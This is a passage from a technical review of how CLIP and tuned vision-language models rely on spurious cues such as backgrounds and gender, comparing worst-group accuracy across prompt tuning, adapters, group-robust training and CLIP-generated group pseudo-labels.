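| BLIP | 15.1 | 45.5 | 64.5 | 28.9 | 90.1 | 87.7 |

On CelebA, the failure comes mostly from tuning. Tuning lowers worst-group accuracy by at least 30 points for all six models, while average accuracy rises to between 94% and 95%. For ViT-L/14, the gap between the two grows from 2.9 to 70.6 points. Worst-group accuracy ranges from 62.7% to 82.9% zero-shot but only from 22.2% to 32.2% after tuning, so the training data seem to determine the result almost regardless of which model is tuned.

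On Waterbirds, by contrast, CoOp raises worst-group accuracy for four of the models and lowers it for two. BLIP gains 30 points, but its average accuracy before tuning is only 60.0%, which leaves much room for improvement. ALIGN also starts with a low average, 68.0%, but its gap is only 14.3 points. Tuning raises its average to 82.2% and widens the gap to 55.9 points. In terms of the worked example, tuning can turn d towards both the birds and the backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy depends on which change is larger.

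On MetaShift, one model stays the same and five get slightly worse. If the worst group has about 65 test images, the losses are one to five images each.

The same problem can arise without a prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image embeddings (a *linear probe*), which uses no text. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 65.9% on Waterbirds, 28.3% on CelebA and 87.9% on MetaShift, roughly similar to CoOp's. The embeddings contain enough information to do better on CelebA, because the zero-shot rule is also a linear classifier on the same embeddings and reaches 82.9%.

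With the ResNet-50 encoder the probe did much worse, at 7.9%, 11.9% and 23.1%. Poor training may explain part of the drop. On MetaShift the probe's average accuracy was 71.6%, while the zero-shot rule reached 95.1% with the same embeddings. Jiang and colleagues used one learning rate and one number of epochs for nearly all their baselines, which may not have suited a probe that starts without information from the class names. The ResNet-50 results are therefore weak evidence about spurious correlations.

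### How much of the inherited failure is wording

A low zero-shot score does not prove that CLIP relies on the background either. "Landbird" is a rare word, and the text embedding of "waterbird" may lie close to water scenes because the word contains "water". Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues avoided both words in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). They wrote one text for each bird species in CUB, the source of the bird images in Waterbirds, let CLIP choose the most similar species for each image, and then sorted the species into land and water birds.

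With these texts, ViT-L/14 had a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 43.2% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. For ResNet-50, the figures were 72.9% and 40.0%. Most of the 40-point difference for ViT-L/14 probably comes from the class names, though the two teams may also have prepared their images differently.

Rubinstein and colleagues then measured how much the background still lowers worst-group accuracy. They used the true outlines of the birds to replace everything else with grey, then cropped and enlarged the result. Worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.7%. This 13-point gain is the combined effect of removing the background and enlarging the birds.

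CoOp's 58.4% on Waterbirds is 15 points above the zero-shot rule with the two generic names, but 25 points below the zero-shot rule with species names, which needs no training images. Tuning partly corrected a badly worded prompt, but the model apparently still learned to use the background. Comparing a tuned prompt with a single hand-written one can hide that harm.

### Is it gender, or are blond people just rare?

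Class imbalance is another possible explanation on CelebA. According to Idrissi and colleagues, only 14.9% of its training images show blond hair. A classifier trained on such data should lean towards "not blond" even if it ignores gender, which would lower accuracy for both blond men and blond women.

Log-odds make it possible to separate the two effects. Over the whole training set, the log-odds of being blond are ln(24,267/138,503) = −1.74. Among men they are ln(1,387/66,874) = −3.88. Class imbalance thus accounts for 1.74 of the penalty on blond men, and gender for the other 2.13. Waterbirds has unequal classes as well, as *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out, and its group sizes give the same kind of breakdown:

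| Minority group | From class imbalance | From the spurious attribute | Total log-odds of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | −1.20 | −2.94 | −4.13 |
| Landbirds on water | +1.20 | −2.94 | −1.75 |
| Blond men | −1.74 | −2.13 | −3.88 |

In Waterbirds, the background pushes predictions toward the wrong class equally for both minority groups. Class imbalance pushes predictions toward landbirds, which strengthens this effect for waterbirds on land and partly offsets it for landbirds on water, so waterbirds on land should usually be the worst group.

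Balancing the classes removes only the first column. If the core feature for hair colour alone would classify 90% of people correctly, and scores are normally distributed as before, ordinary training would get 41% of blond men right, training with balanced classes 67%, and training with balanced groups 90%. Under these assumptions, class imbalance causes about half of the drop from 90% to 41%.

The published averages allow a rough check on real data. With ViT-L/14, CoOp has 94.4% average accuracy on CelebA and 23.9% on its worst group. That group must be blond men, because every other group is so large that accuracy this low would pull the average well below 94.4%. CoOp misclassifies about 1,118 of the 19,962 test images, and 137 of these are blond men. Even if all the other errors were on blond women, CoOp would still classify at least 60% of blond women correctly. Its accuracy is therefore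 at least 36 points lower on blond men than on blond women, although both belong to the rare class.

This is strong evidence that class imbalance isn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much is due to gender. If blond hair is harder to recognise on men, perhaps because less of it is visible, the same bias towards predicting "not blond" would cause more errors on blond men than on blond women. *DDB* (2025) notes that hair length and waviness also correlate with blondness in CelebA, so a model might fail on blond men because their hair is short, without using any feature of the face.

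The direct test would be to run CoOp with balanced classes, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. Their closest baseline is AFR, which gives more weight to held-out images on which a first model does badly. They applied it to a linear probe. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, AFR raised worst-group accuracy from the plain probe's 28.3% to 81.1%, while average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 94.5%. The worst-group gain on Waterbirds was smaller, from 65.9% to 76.0%.

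Hill and colleagues note that setting γ = 0 removes the weighting by the first model's errors, which reduces AFR to retraining with class-balanced weights. Jiang and colleagues do not report a run with γ = 0, so the gain of 53 points on CelebA could come from balancing the classes, from weighting by errors or from both. AFR also had group annotations for the validation set, while the plain probe had none.

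For networks without text, class balancing is a serious baseline. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) calls it surprisingly powerful for raising worst-group accuracy without group annotations. Hill and colleagues compared three versions on a ResNet-50: discarding images from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and multiplying the loss on the smaller class. On CelebA, discarding worked best when they trained the whole network, and multiplying the loss worked very badly. Retraining only the last layer with balanced classes brought the network trained with the multiplied loss to about the level of the best one. They attribute the failure to how a deep network trains under such weights, a problem that a linear layer on fixed features does not have. CoOp also works on fixed image embeddings, so class balancing might be equally stable there, but this is a guess.

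Class balancing helps partly because it also balances the groups a little. Discarding enough images of people without blond hair from CelebA to make the classes equal raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. Men without blond hair still outnumber blond men by more than eight to one. *HSFM* (2026) likewise describes blond men as a clear minority in a class-balanced split of CelebA.

*HSFM* also includes a version of the dataset with 5,000 blond women, 5,000 men without blond hair, and 100 images each of blond men and women without blond hair. The two classes are the same size, so the entire log-odds penalty on the minority groups, ln(50) = 3.91, comes from gender and features correlated with it. Tuning CLIP on this version would show how far worst-group accuracy falls without class imbalance.

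The two causes probably reinforce each other. In *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024), an ordinarily trained model relied heavily on spurious attributes when it predicted "blond", and much less when predicting "not blond". When blond hair is rare, hair colour alone often gives too little evidence to overcome the model's bias towards "not blond", so a second cue can decide the prediction.

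### Does CLIP's pre-training protect against such cues?

Tuning can only use what the frozen image encoder records, so it matters how strongly CLIP's embeddings depend on backgrounds. In early tests on altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, CLIP lost much less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet. This advantage doesn't come only from CLIP having seen similar pictures among its hundreds of millions of training images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do, and the retrained models kept most of their advantage.

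Wang and colleagues objected that those tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, so they built CounterAnimal to target CLIP's. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share nature observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M dataset, and kept animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which accuracy was highest, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it was lowest. The dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Polar bears, for example, are on snow in the easy group (97.6% correct) and on grass in the hard group (70.9%).

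Every model in the table had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to select the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
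| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on the easy photographs, but on the harder ones CLIP's accuracy drops 15.1 points and the ImageNet model's drops 10.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these particular correlations, and that larger CLIP models are more robust than smaller ones.

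The selection makes the comparison hard to interpret. Choosing photographs by one CLIP model's errors inflates that model's drop in accuracy, so Wang and colleagues leave out its architecture and training set when they study the effect of scale. Other CLIP models also lose accuracy, which shows that the pattern is not limited to that model. But ImageNet networks lose accuracy too, so the hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than the background.

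Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds with grey. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the accuracy gap between easy and hard photographs shrank by less than half, from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For some other CLIP models it hardly changed. Their method uses the correct class to find the animal, by picking the image region that best matches it, but this should help on both easy and hard photographs.

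Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Concept Regions Matter*. They grouped the patches of each image into regions, hid one region at a time from CLIP, and recorded how much the similarity between image and text fell. They attributed an error to the background if the regions that mattered most lay outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors to the background. Most of the others were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. However, this method would miss errors in which the cat mattered most but the background tipped a close decision between two cat species.

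To change backgrounds directly, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. A few classes hardly changed, while others lost more than 50 points. Some of the fall may come from the editing, which can also alter the object or make the picture look unnatural. Still, CLIP seems to depend on backgrounds more than its errors on CounterAnimal alone would prove. Researchers continue to use CounterAnimal, as in *SwordBench* (2026), but the accuracy drop on it is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the backgrounds in its photographs.

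Pre-training can pick up a background for the same reason that tuning does. If captions about polar bears usually accompany pictures with snow, recognising snow helps to match images with captions. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for simplified linear encoders, with one object feature and one background feature that nearly always agree in training. When the background feature is strong enough, the error on images that break the pairing is at least 1 − Φ(κ), apart from a term that vanishes with more data. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

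κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²)

Here the object feature has mean 1 and spread σ, the background feature has mean μ and spread s, and p is the share of training images in which the two agree. With σ = 1, μ = 2, s = 0.5 and p close to 1, κ is −0.4 and the model misclassifies at least 66% of the exceptions, although the object feature alone would classify 84% of them correctly.

They also tested whether better captions would help. They made a dataset of nine kinds of object, in which 80% of each kind's training images had the same background colour, and fine-tuned CLIP on it with its original loss. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the background colour. Neither kind made CLIP noticeably more robust to changes in colour than ordinary supervised training did.

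By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, in a test of how well a model separates real members of an ImageNet class from misleading look-alikes. This agrees with the CelebA results, where the zero-shot rule does far better on the worst group than a linear probe trained on the same embeddings. Any protection that pre-training gives CLIP on CelebA lies in the relation between its image and text vectors, and CoOp changes the text vectors.

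## 2022 to 2024: robust tuning of a frozen CLIP, with and without group labels

The first attempts to make a tuned CLIP more robust mostly left the text prompt unchanged and adjusted the image embeddings. Retraining the encoders was too expensive for most users, so researchers kept them frozen and trained a small component at the end of the image encoder or after it. Robust versions of prompt tuning followed in 2024, raising the question of whether the image embeddings need to change.

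### Contrastive adapters

An *adapter* is a small network that takes a finished embedding and returns a modified one. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, used adapters with two layers:

f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ u)

Here u is the image embedding, W₁ compresses it into a shorter vector, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ restores the original length. The zero-shot rule then compares the result with the unchanged class texts. For CLIP's ResNet-50, the adapter has about 263,000 parameters, 1% as many as a standard ResNet-50.

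Ordinary training of the adapter had mixed results. With ResNet-50, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% zero-shot to 60.8%, but lowered it on CelebA from 74.0% to 36.1%. Zhang and Ré also trained linear probes, and Jiang and colleagues list identical probe scores for these two datasets, including the very low ones for ResNet-50. They probably took these scores from Zhang and Ré, in which case the training settings Jiang and colleagues used cannot explain the low ones.

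Zhang and Ré noticed that worst-group accuracy was low when images of the same class but different groups had dissimilar embeddings. Ordinary training only moves each image towards its class text, and on CelebA this did not reliably bring the groups closer together. Their method, contrastive adapting, therefore also compares images with each other:

1. Classify all training images zero-shot.
2. Choose an image that CLIP misclassified, the *anchor*.
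3. Choose P images of the same class that CLIP classified correctly, the *positives*. These probably come from another group.
4. Choose the images of other classes whose embeddings are nearest to the anchor, the *negatives*.
5. Train the adapter to make the anchor more similar to the positives than to the negatives.

The loss for one anchor is

−(1/P) Σₚ log [exp(sₚ/τ) / (exp(sₚ/τ) + Σₘ exp(sₘ/τ))]

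where sₚ and sₘ are the anchor's cosine similarities with a positive and a negative after the adapter. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a waterbird on land has similarity 0.6 with a waterbird on water and 0.8 with a landbird on land. With only these two comparisons the loss is 2.13. If training swaps the two similarities, it falls to 0.13. The adapter also trains on the usual classification loss, with the misclassified images repeated until they are as numerous as the others. Training uses class labels only, but the choice of settings uses group annotations for the validation set.

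The table shows worst-group accuracies from the same experiments. The fourth row is a linear probe trained on images that CLIP had classified correctly and images it had misclassified, with the smaller set repeated to balance the two.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 25.7% | 74.0% | 62.1% |
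| Linear probe | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| Adapter, ordinary training | 60.8% | 78.4% | 36.1% | 36.7% |
| Linear probe, balanced by zero-shot errors | 51.3% | 65.9% | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |

On CelebA, balancing by errors accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The contrastive adapter scores less than a point higher, a difference of one or two portraits if blond men are the worst group. On Waterbirds, the adapter scores much higher.

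One reason may be that zero-shot errors are a poor guide to the minority groups in Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) reports zero-shot accuracy in each group for a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The model recognised 34.0% of the waterbirds on land and only 55.6% of those on water. At these rates, CLIP would misclassify about 37 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and 469 of the 1,057 on water. Land backgrounds would make up 7% of the misclassified waterbirds, only slightly more than the 5% among all waterbirds, so repeating the misclassified images does little to weaken the correlation. The contrastive loss can still weaken it through the negatives. The landbirds most similar to a waterbird on land probably have land behind them too, so the adapter has to use the bird to tell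 them apart.

The adapters also needed few images. With 100 training images from Waterbirds, only one of them from the smallest group, worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above zero-shot and 42.6 points above SSA, which trains a whole ResNet-50. With the full training set, SSA did better, reaching 89.0% against 83.7% for the adapter. Contrastive training did worse than ordinary training when the groups were already about equal in size. On Living-17, where the groups are kinds of animal within a broader class, the contrastive ResNet-50 adapter reached 62.0% and the ordinarily trained one 70.7%.

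### Training the end of the image encoder

Yang and colleagues froze both of CLIP's encoders except for the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the shared embedding space. They started from CLIP's original loss and matched each image with sentences containing its class name. They then added terms that pull together embeddings of the same class and push apart those of different classes.

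A further term for the spurious attribute comes in two versions. The image version pulls together images of one group, such as waterbirds on water, and pushes them away from the other groups. It needs group annotations for the training set. The language version does the same with texts, so it needs only the attribute's name. To find candidate attributes, Yang and colleagues ran an object detector over the training images and compared CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each detected object. A person then decided whether the object belonged to the class. In ImageNet, they found that CLIP's ResNet-50 recognised only 30.8% of baby pacifiers when there was no baby in the picture.

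They stopped training at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so every method in their Waterbirds comparison used validation annotations:

| Training of the projection layers | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 54.4% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 96.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
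| CLIP's original loss | 77.1% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| With the language version | 77.5% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| With the image version | 77.5% | 83.2% | 90.5% | 96.9% |

The terms designed to remove the spurious correlation added at most 0.8 points to worst-group accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training came from CLIP's original loss, which uses no information about backgrounds.

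The extra terms had a clearer effect on Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues scored how well the highlighted region for the correct class overlaps the bird, compared with the region for the wrong class. A score of 0.5 means both regions overlap it equally well. In the worst group, the model scored 0.13 after tuning with CLIP's original loss, 0.50 with the language version and 0.59 with the image version. Pretrained CLIP already scored 0.48, so the language version mostly prevented the drop that tuning with the original loss caused. For ViT-L/14, all three losses gave scores of about 0.7.

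They left out CelebA because pretrained CLIP did not do worse on blond men. But CelebA is where ordinary tuning does the most harm, so their experiments do not test the hardest case for a tuning method.

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) trains only the projection at the end of the image encoder and uses no group annotations in training. The method first trains this projection in the ordinary way and collects the training images that the model misclassifies. A contrastive loss then pulls each of these images towards correctly classified images of its class and towards the class centroid, a running average of such images. It also pushes the misclassified images away from randomly chosen images of other classes. Later papers call this version DPS+RNS, for "dynamic positive centroid sampling" and "random negative sampling". A second loss pulls together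 images of the same class across the whole training set, which prevents overfitting to the small set of errors. Without this second loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 76.9% to 69.7% for ResNet-50 and from 88.2% to 87.1% for the paper's ViT model.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) places this method with contrastive adapters as efficient tuning that uses no group labels in training. You et al. describe their method as needing no group annotations at all, but they plotted worst-group accuracy on a validation set during training, which requires group annotations for that set.

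With the ViT model, DPS+RNS reached worst-group accuracies of 88.2% on Waterbirds, 84.8% on CelebA and 93.7% on MetaShift, against 57.9%, 23.3% and 89.2% for ordinary training. The difference on MetaShift would be about three images if the worst group has 65. You et al. also report higher scores than contrastive adapters on every dataset, but this comparison depends on how well they ran the older method. With ResNet-50, they report 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA for contrastive adapters, against 76.9% and 73.7% for DPS+RNS. Zhang and Ré had reported 83.7% and 90.0% for the same adapters. With the ViT models, the original adapter results and DPS+RNS are within two points of each other on both datasets.

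### Balancing the groups while tuning a prompt

*Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) uses group annotations to tune prompts. Its method, CPT, needs them for both the training and validation sets. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss, but that loss may be high only because of a few mislabelled images. CPT instead tries to make the group losses equal while still lowering them.

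It measures how equal the losses are by using the softmax function to turn them into shares that sum to 1, then calculating the entropy of the shares. Suppose the four Waterbirds groups have losses of 0.1, 0.6, 1.6 and 0.2, where 1.6 is the loss for waterbirds on land. The shares are 12%, 20%, 54% and 13%, and their entropy is 1.18. The maximum for four groups is ln 4 = 1.39, which occurs when all losses are equal.

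Raising the entropy is not enough, because it can also increase when the low losses get worse. In the example, the direction that raises entropy fastest combines the four groups' gradients with weights of −0.11, −0.09, +0.31 and −0.11. A training step in this direction would lower the loss on waterbirds on land but tend to raise the others. CPT therefore looks for weights that are not negative and sum to 1, and whose combined gradient is as close as possible to the entropy direction. Two further conditions apply:

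- The step must not increase the loss of the group that currently has the highest one.
- For every other group, the step must be no worse than the pure entropy direction.

With only four groups, finding the weights is a small linear programming problem. Once the losses are nearly equal, CPT gives every group the same weight.

Users can shift the balance between groups by multiplying each group's loss by a weight before CPT equalises the losses. On CelebA, after one pass through the data, accuracy on blond men was 91.7% with equal weights and 95.6% when their weight was doubled. With the doubled weight, a different group had the lowest accuracy, 91.1%.

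Phan and colleagues first tested CPT on an image-only vision transformer, with trainable vectors at every layer. Ordinary prompt tuning reached worst-group accuracies of 64.4% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA, while CPT reached 93.5% and 92.0%. On their version of MetaShift, which tests cats and dogs on shelves, a context absent from training, CPT raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 77.0%. Giving each group the same weight already reached 74.7%, so the entropy step contributed only a small part of that gain. These prompts are inside the image encoder, so they change the image embeddings.

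CPT adapts CLIP by training a text prompt of 16 vectors, as CoOp does, which leaves the image embeddings unchanged. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with ordinary training, 90.5% with Group DRO and 91.9% with CPT. With ResNet-50, the figures were 64.6%, 76.7% and 79.8%.

The 84.3% is surprisingly high for ordinary prompt tuning. Jiang and colleagues later reported 58.4% for CoOp with ViT-L/14. Phan and colleagues used the version of that model for larger images. In their main experiments, they also stopped training when worst-group validation accuracy was highest, while Jiang and colleagues trained for a fixed 50 epochs. If the stopping point explains most of the difference, using validation annotations alone to choose it improved the prompt more than CPT's balancing did.

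### Separating features without group annotations

Decoupled prompt tuning tries to remove the spurious part of an embedding without group labels. CoOPood, by Zhang and colleagues, uses two projection layers to split each image embedding into an invariant and a spurious part. Training pulls the text embedding towards the invariant part and pushes it away from the spurious part. According to *DiMPLe* (2025), a successor that also splits the text features, CoOPood keeps the two parts distinct by minimising the information they share given the label.

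This condition cannot determine which part is invariant. In Waterbirds, bird and background are roughly independent within each class, so the condition would hold equally well if the "invariant" part contained the background. The background also predicts the label for 95% of the training images, so requiring the invariant part to predict the label would not exclude it. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result applies here, because an algorithm cannot tell the two features apart without further information or assumptions. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on several datasets whose test images differ from the training images, but this does not measure worst-group accuracy under a known spurious correlation.

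*Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CoOp learns features that generalise first and spurious ones later. Its method, Subspace Prompt Tuning, records the prompt at several early points in training, then repeats the training and allows only changes in the directions the prompt took early on. But the paper uses "spurious" to refer to overfitting in general. A background that predicts 95% of the labels is probably easy to learn early, as JTT assumes, in which case the restriction would preserve the prompt's reliance on it.

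### Do the frozen embeddings need to change?

These methods left a dispute over whether the problem lies in CLIP's image embeddings or in the choice of text vectors. Better text vectors are enough to classify every group well if the image embeddings keep bird and background sufficiently separate, but no text prompt can do so if the embeddings mix them too thoroughly.

You et al. argued that the image representation needs correction. They plotted CLIP's embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE and UMAP, methods that try to keep similar vectors close together. Images from Waterbirds clustered more by background than by bird before tuning and after ordinary training, but clustered by bird after training with their method. This shows that backgrounds strongly influence the similarity between images. However, a direction among the embedding's hundreds of dimensions could still separate the birds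 well, and a classifier needs only one.

Zhang and Ré argued instead that the frozen embeddings already contain the necessary information, even though their method changes the embeddings. An adapter receives only the frozen embedding, so it cannot add details about the bird that the encoder failed to record. Its worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 therefore means that the embeddings held enough information to classify most images in every group. They add that this may not hold for tasks whose images are very different from CLIP's pre-training data. Their result also doesn't show whether a text prompt could use the information, because an adapter can learn a curved boundary between the classes and a prompt cannot.

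The most direct evidence comes from Phan and colleagues, who applied CPT both to a text prompt and to the layers that Yang and colleagues had trained. They also ran Group DRO on the text prompt and compared the results with those that Yang and colleagues had reported for Group DRO on the other layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for these runs, all of which used group annotations for training.

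| Trained part | Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Group DRO | 76.7% | 90.5% |
| End of image encoder | Group DRO | 73.7% | 90.8% |
| Text prompt | CPT | 79.8% | 91.9% |
| End of image encoder | CPT | 82.8% | 92.9% |

For ViT-L/14, changing the image embeddings gains one point at most. It is also mathematically close to changing the text vectors. The last layer multiplies a 1,024-number vector v by a matrix A to produce the 768-number embedding. With two classes, the decision depends on the sign of d · (Av), where d is the difference between the text vectors. This equals (Aᵀd) · v, so training either A or d produces a flat boundary in the space of v. Training A only makes more directions available, including some that the original matrix discards.

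The last layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 has 14.8 million trained parameters, which matches the size of an attention layer that combines features from different parts of the picture. Training this layer can reduce the background's contribution before the embedding is formed. It was three points better than training the text prompt when both used CPT, but three points worse when both used Group DRO. The CPT comparison counts for more because the two Group DRO results come from different teams, whose settings may have differed. Contrastive adapters reached 83.7% on this model without group annotations in training, which suggests that a flat boundary misses some of the information in its embeddings.

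By 2024, there was good evidence that a text prompt could be enough for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, at least when people had annotated the groups. There was much less evidence for CelebA. You et al. reached 88.3% on CelebA by training the end of the ViT image encoder with Group DRO, but Phan et al. tested text prompts for CLIP only on Waterbirds. Jiang et al. tested them on CelebA in 2025, using pseudo-labels instead of human annotations.

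## 2023 to 2024: CLIP as the labeller of spurious attributes

CLIP's zero-shot rule can sort images by background or gender as well as by class, so it can produce the group labels that Group DRO needs. Ghosal and Li described how to do this in an appendix to their PG-DRO paper and wrote that nobody had tried CLIP for this before. They used the labels to train a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, and the other work from 2023 and 2024 described here did the same. Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to prompt tuning in 2025.

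### Labelling one image

Take a training image of a mallard in front of a bamboo forest. The dataset already gives its class, waterbird. Labelling the background takes three steps:

1. Write a description for each value of the attribute. Jiang and colleagues use "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water".
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of each description. Suppose it is 0.26 for the forest and 0.23 for the water.
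3. Choose the closest description, here the forest, and combine it with the class. The mallard goes into the group of waterbirds on land.

CLIP only has to tell a forest from water, not recognise the mallard as a waterbird, which it does badly when the prompts use the generic class names. The pseudo-labels only affect training, so the finished classifier needs neither CLIP nor the descriptions.

The person who writes the descriptions supplies the information that Lin and colleagues showed is missing from images and class labels. CLIP learned in pre-training what forests and water look like, so two sentences can replace 4,795 annotations.

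### Soft groups

A picture of a lakeshore might have a similarity of 0.250 for land and 0.245 for water, so choosing the larger one would be nearly arbitrary. PG-DRO avoids this choice by splitting the image's loss between the two groups. When CLIP is the labeller, the zero-shot rule gives the probability P(e | x) of each value e of the attribute, using descriptions of the attribute in place of the class texts. At a temperature T of 0.01, the probability of land is 95% for the mallard and 62% for the lakeshore picture.

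An image's membership in a group, Q_g(x), is P(e | x) if the group combines the image's class with e, and zero if the group belongs to another class. PG-DRO then minimises

max over groups g of [ (1/ñ_g) Σᵢ Q_g(xᵢ) ℓᵢ + C/√ñ_g ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and ñ_g is the sum of all memberships in group g, which replaces the number of images. The last term is the correction for small groups from Group DRO. If every membership is 0 or 1, the whole formula reduces to Group DRO.

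Soft membership matters most in small groups. Suppose the lakeshore picture shows a waterbird, and the group of waterbirds on land has 56 other images. The picture has 1.8% of the weight in that group's mean loss with a hard label and 1.1% with a soft label, which assigns the rest of its membership to the much larger group of waterbirds on water.

The temperature does not affect hard labels, but it can make soft ones useless. At T = 1, CLIP would give the mallard a 51% probability of land and would split nearly every other image about evenly too. The land and water groups within each class would then have almost the same mean loss, so the method could correct only for differences between classes.

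Ghosal and Li also tested soft groups on 4,000 artificial data points, 95% of which followed the spurious correlation. They trained a small network on 100 labelled points to predict the attribute, and its predictions were uncertain for some points in the minority groups. Converting these predictions to hard labels turned some of the uncertainty into errors. With soft labels, the final classifier relied more on the core feature.

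### Results with CLIP's labels

Ghosal and Li compared hard and soft groups for several sources of labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies for ResNet-50. SSA, the method of Nam and colleagues, learns the attribute from both annotated and unannotated images.

| Source of the training labels | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the annotated validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
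| Network trained on 5% of that set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| SSA, full validation set | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| SSA, 5% of that set | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft groups did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. In the same experiments, group DRO with human annotations of the whole training set reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. CLIP's soft labels came within 1.3 points of human annotation on Waterbirds and matched it on CelebA. CLIP's labels were slightly better on Waterbirds than those of Ghosal and Li's network trained on 5% of the validation set, and slightly worse on CelebA. The network trained on the full validation set did better than CLIP on both. Ghosal and Li's figures therefore do not support their statement that CLIP's labels beat those of their trained network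 on both datasets.

CLIP's main advantage was cost. Labelling took 0.2 hours on Waterbirds and 0.6 hours on CelebA, compared with 7.3 and 5.2 hours for SSA.

Ghosal and Li list the CLIP runs as using no group annotations, but they chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy and do not specify whether CLIP or people labelled the validation groups in these runs. This leaves it unclear how well their method would work without any group annotations, since JTT had lost more than 20 points on Waterbirds when tuned without them.

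They also checked the Waterbirds labels against the true backgrounds:

| Source of the labels | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, full validation set | 94.7% | 96.2% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 97.3% | 88.6% | 83.9% | 98.3% |

CLIP labels backgrounds less accurately in both minority groups. Ghosal and Li attribute its errors on waterbirds on land to ambiguous backgrounds that simple prompts do not capture. But ambiguous water scenes should cause errors about as often behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, and CLIP mislabels the background for 11.4% of landbirds on water and only 1.7% of waterbirds on water. The bird itself probably affects the background label, because a picture of a waterbird resembles descriptions that mention water. The background pseudo-label is then partly a label for the class,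 and its errors are concentrated in the images that break the correlation.

Even so, CLIP's minority groups contain fewer wrong images than SSA's. Given the group sizes in the training set, these accuracies mean that CLIP puts 65 images into the group of waterbirds on land, 47 of them correctly. SSA finds 52 of the 56 actual waterbirds on land but adds about 38 waterbirds on water, so 58% of its group is correct, compared with 72% of CLIP's. Accuracy on the large groups matters because even a small error rate among the 1,057 waterbirds on water can add many wrong images to a group of 56.

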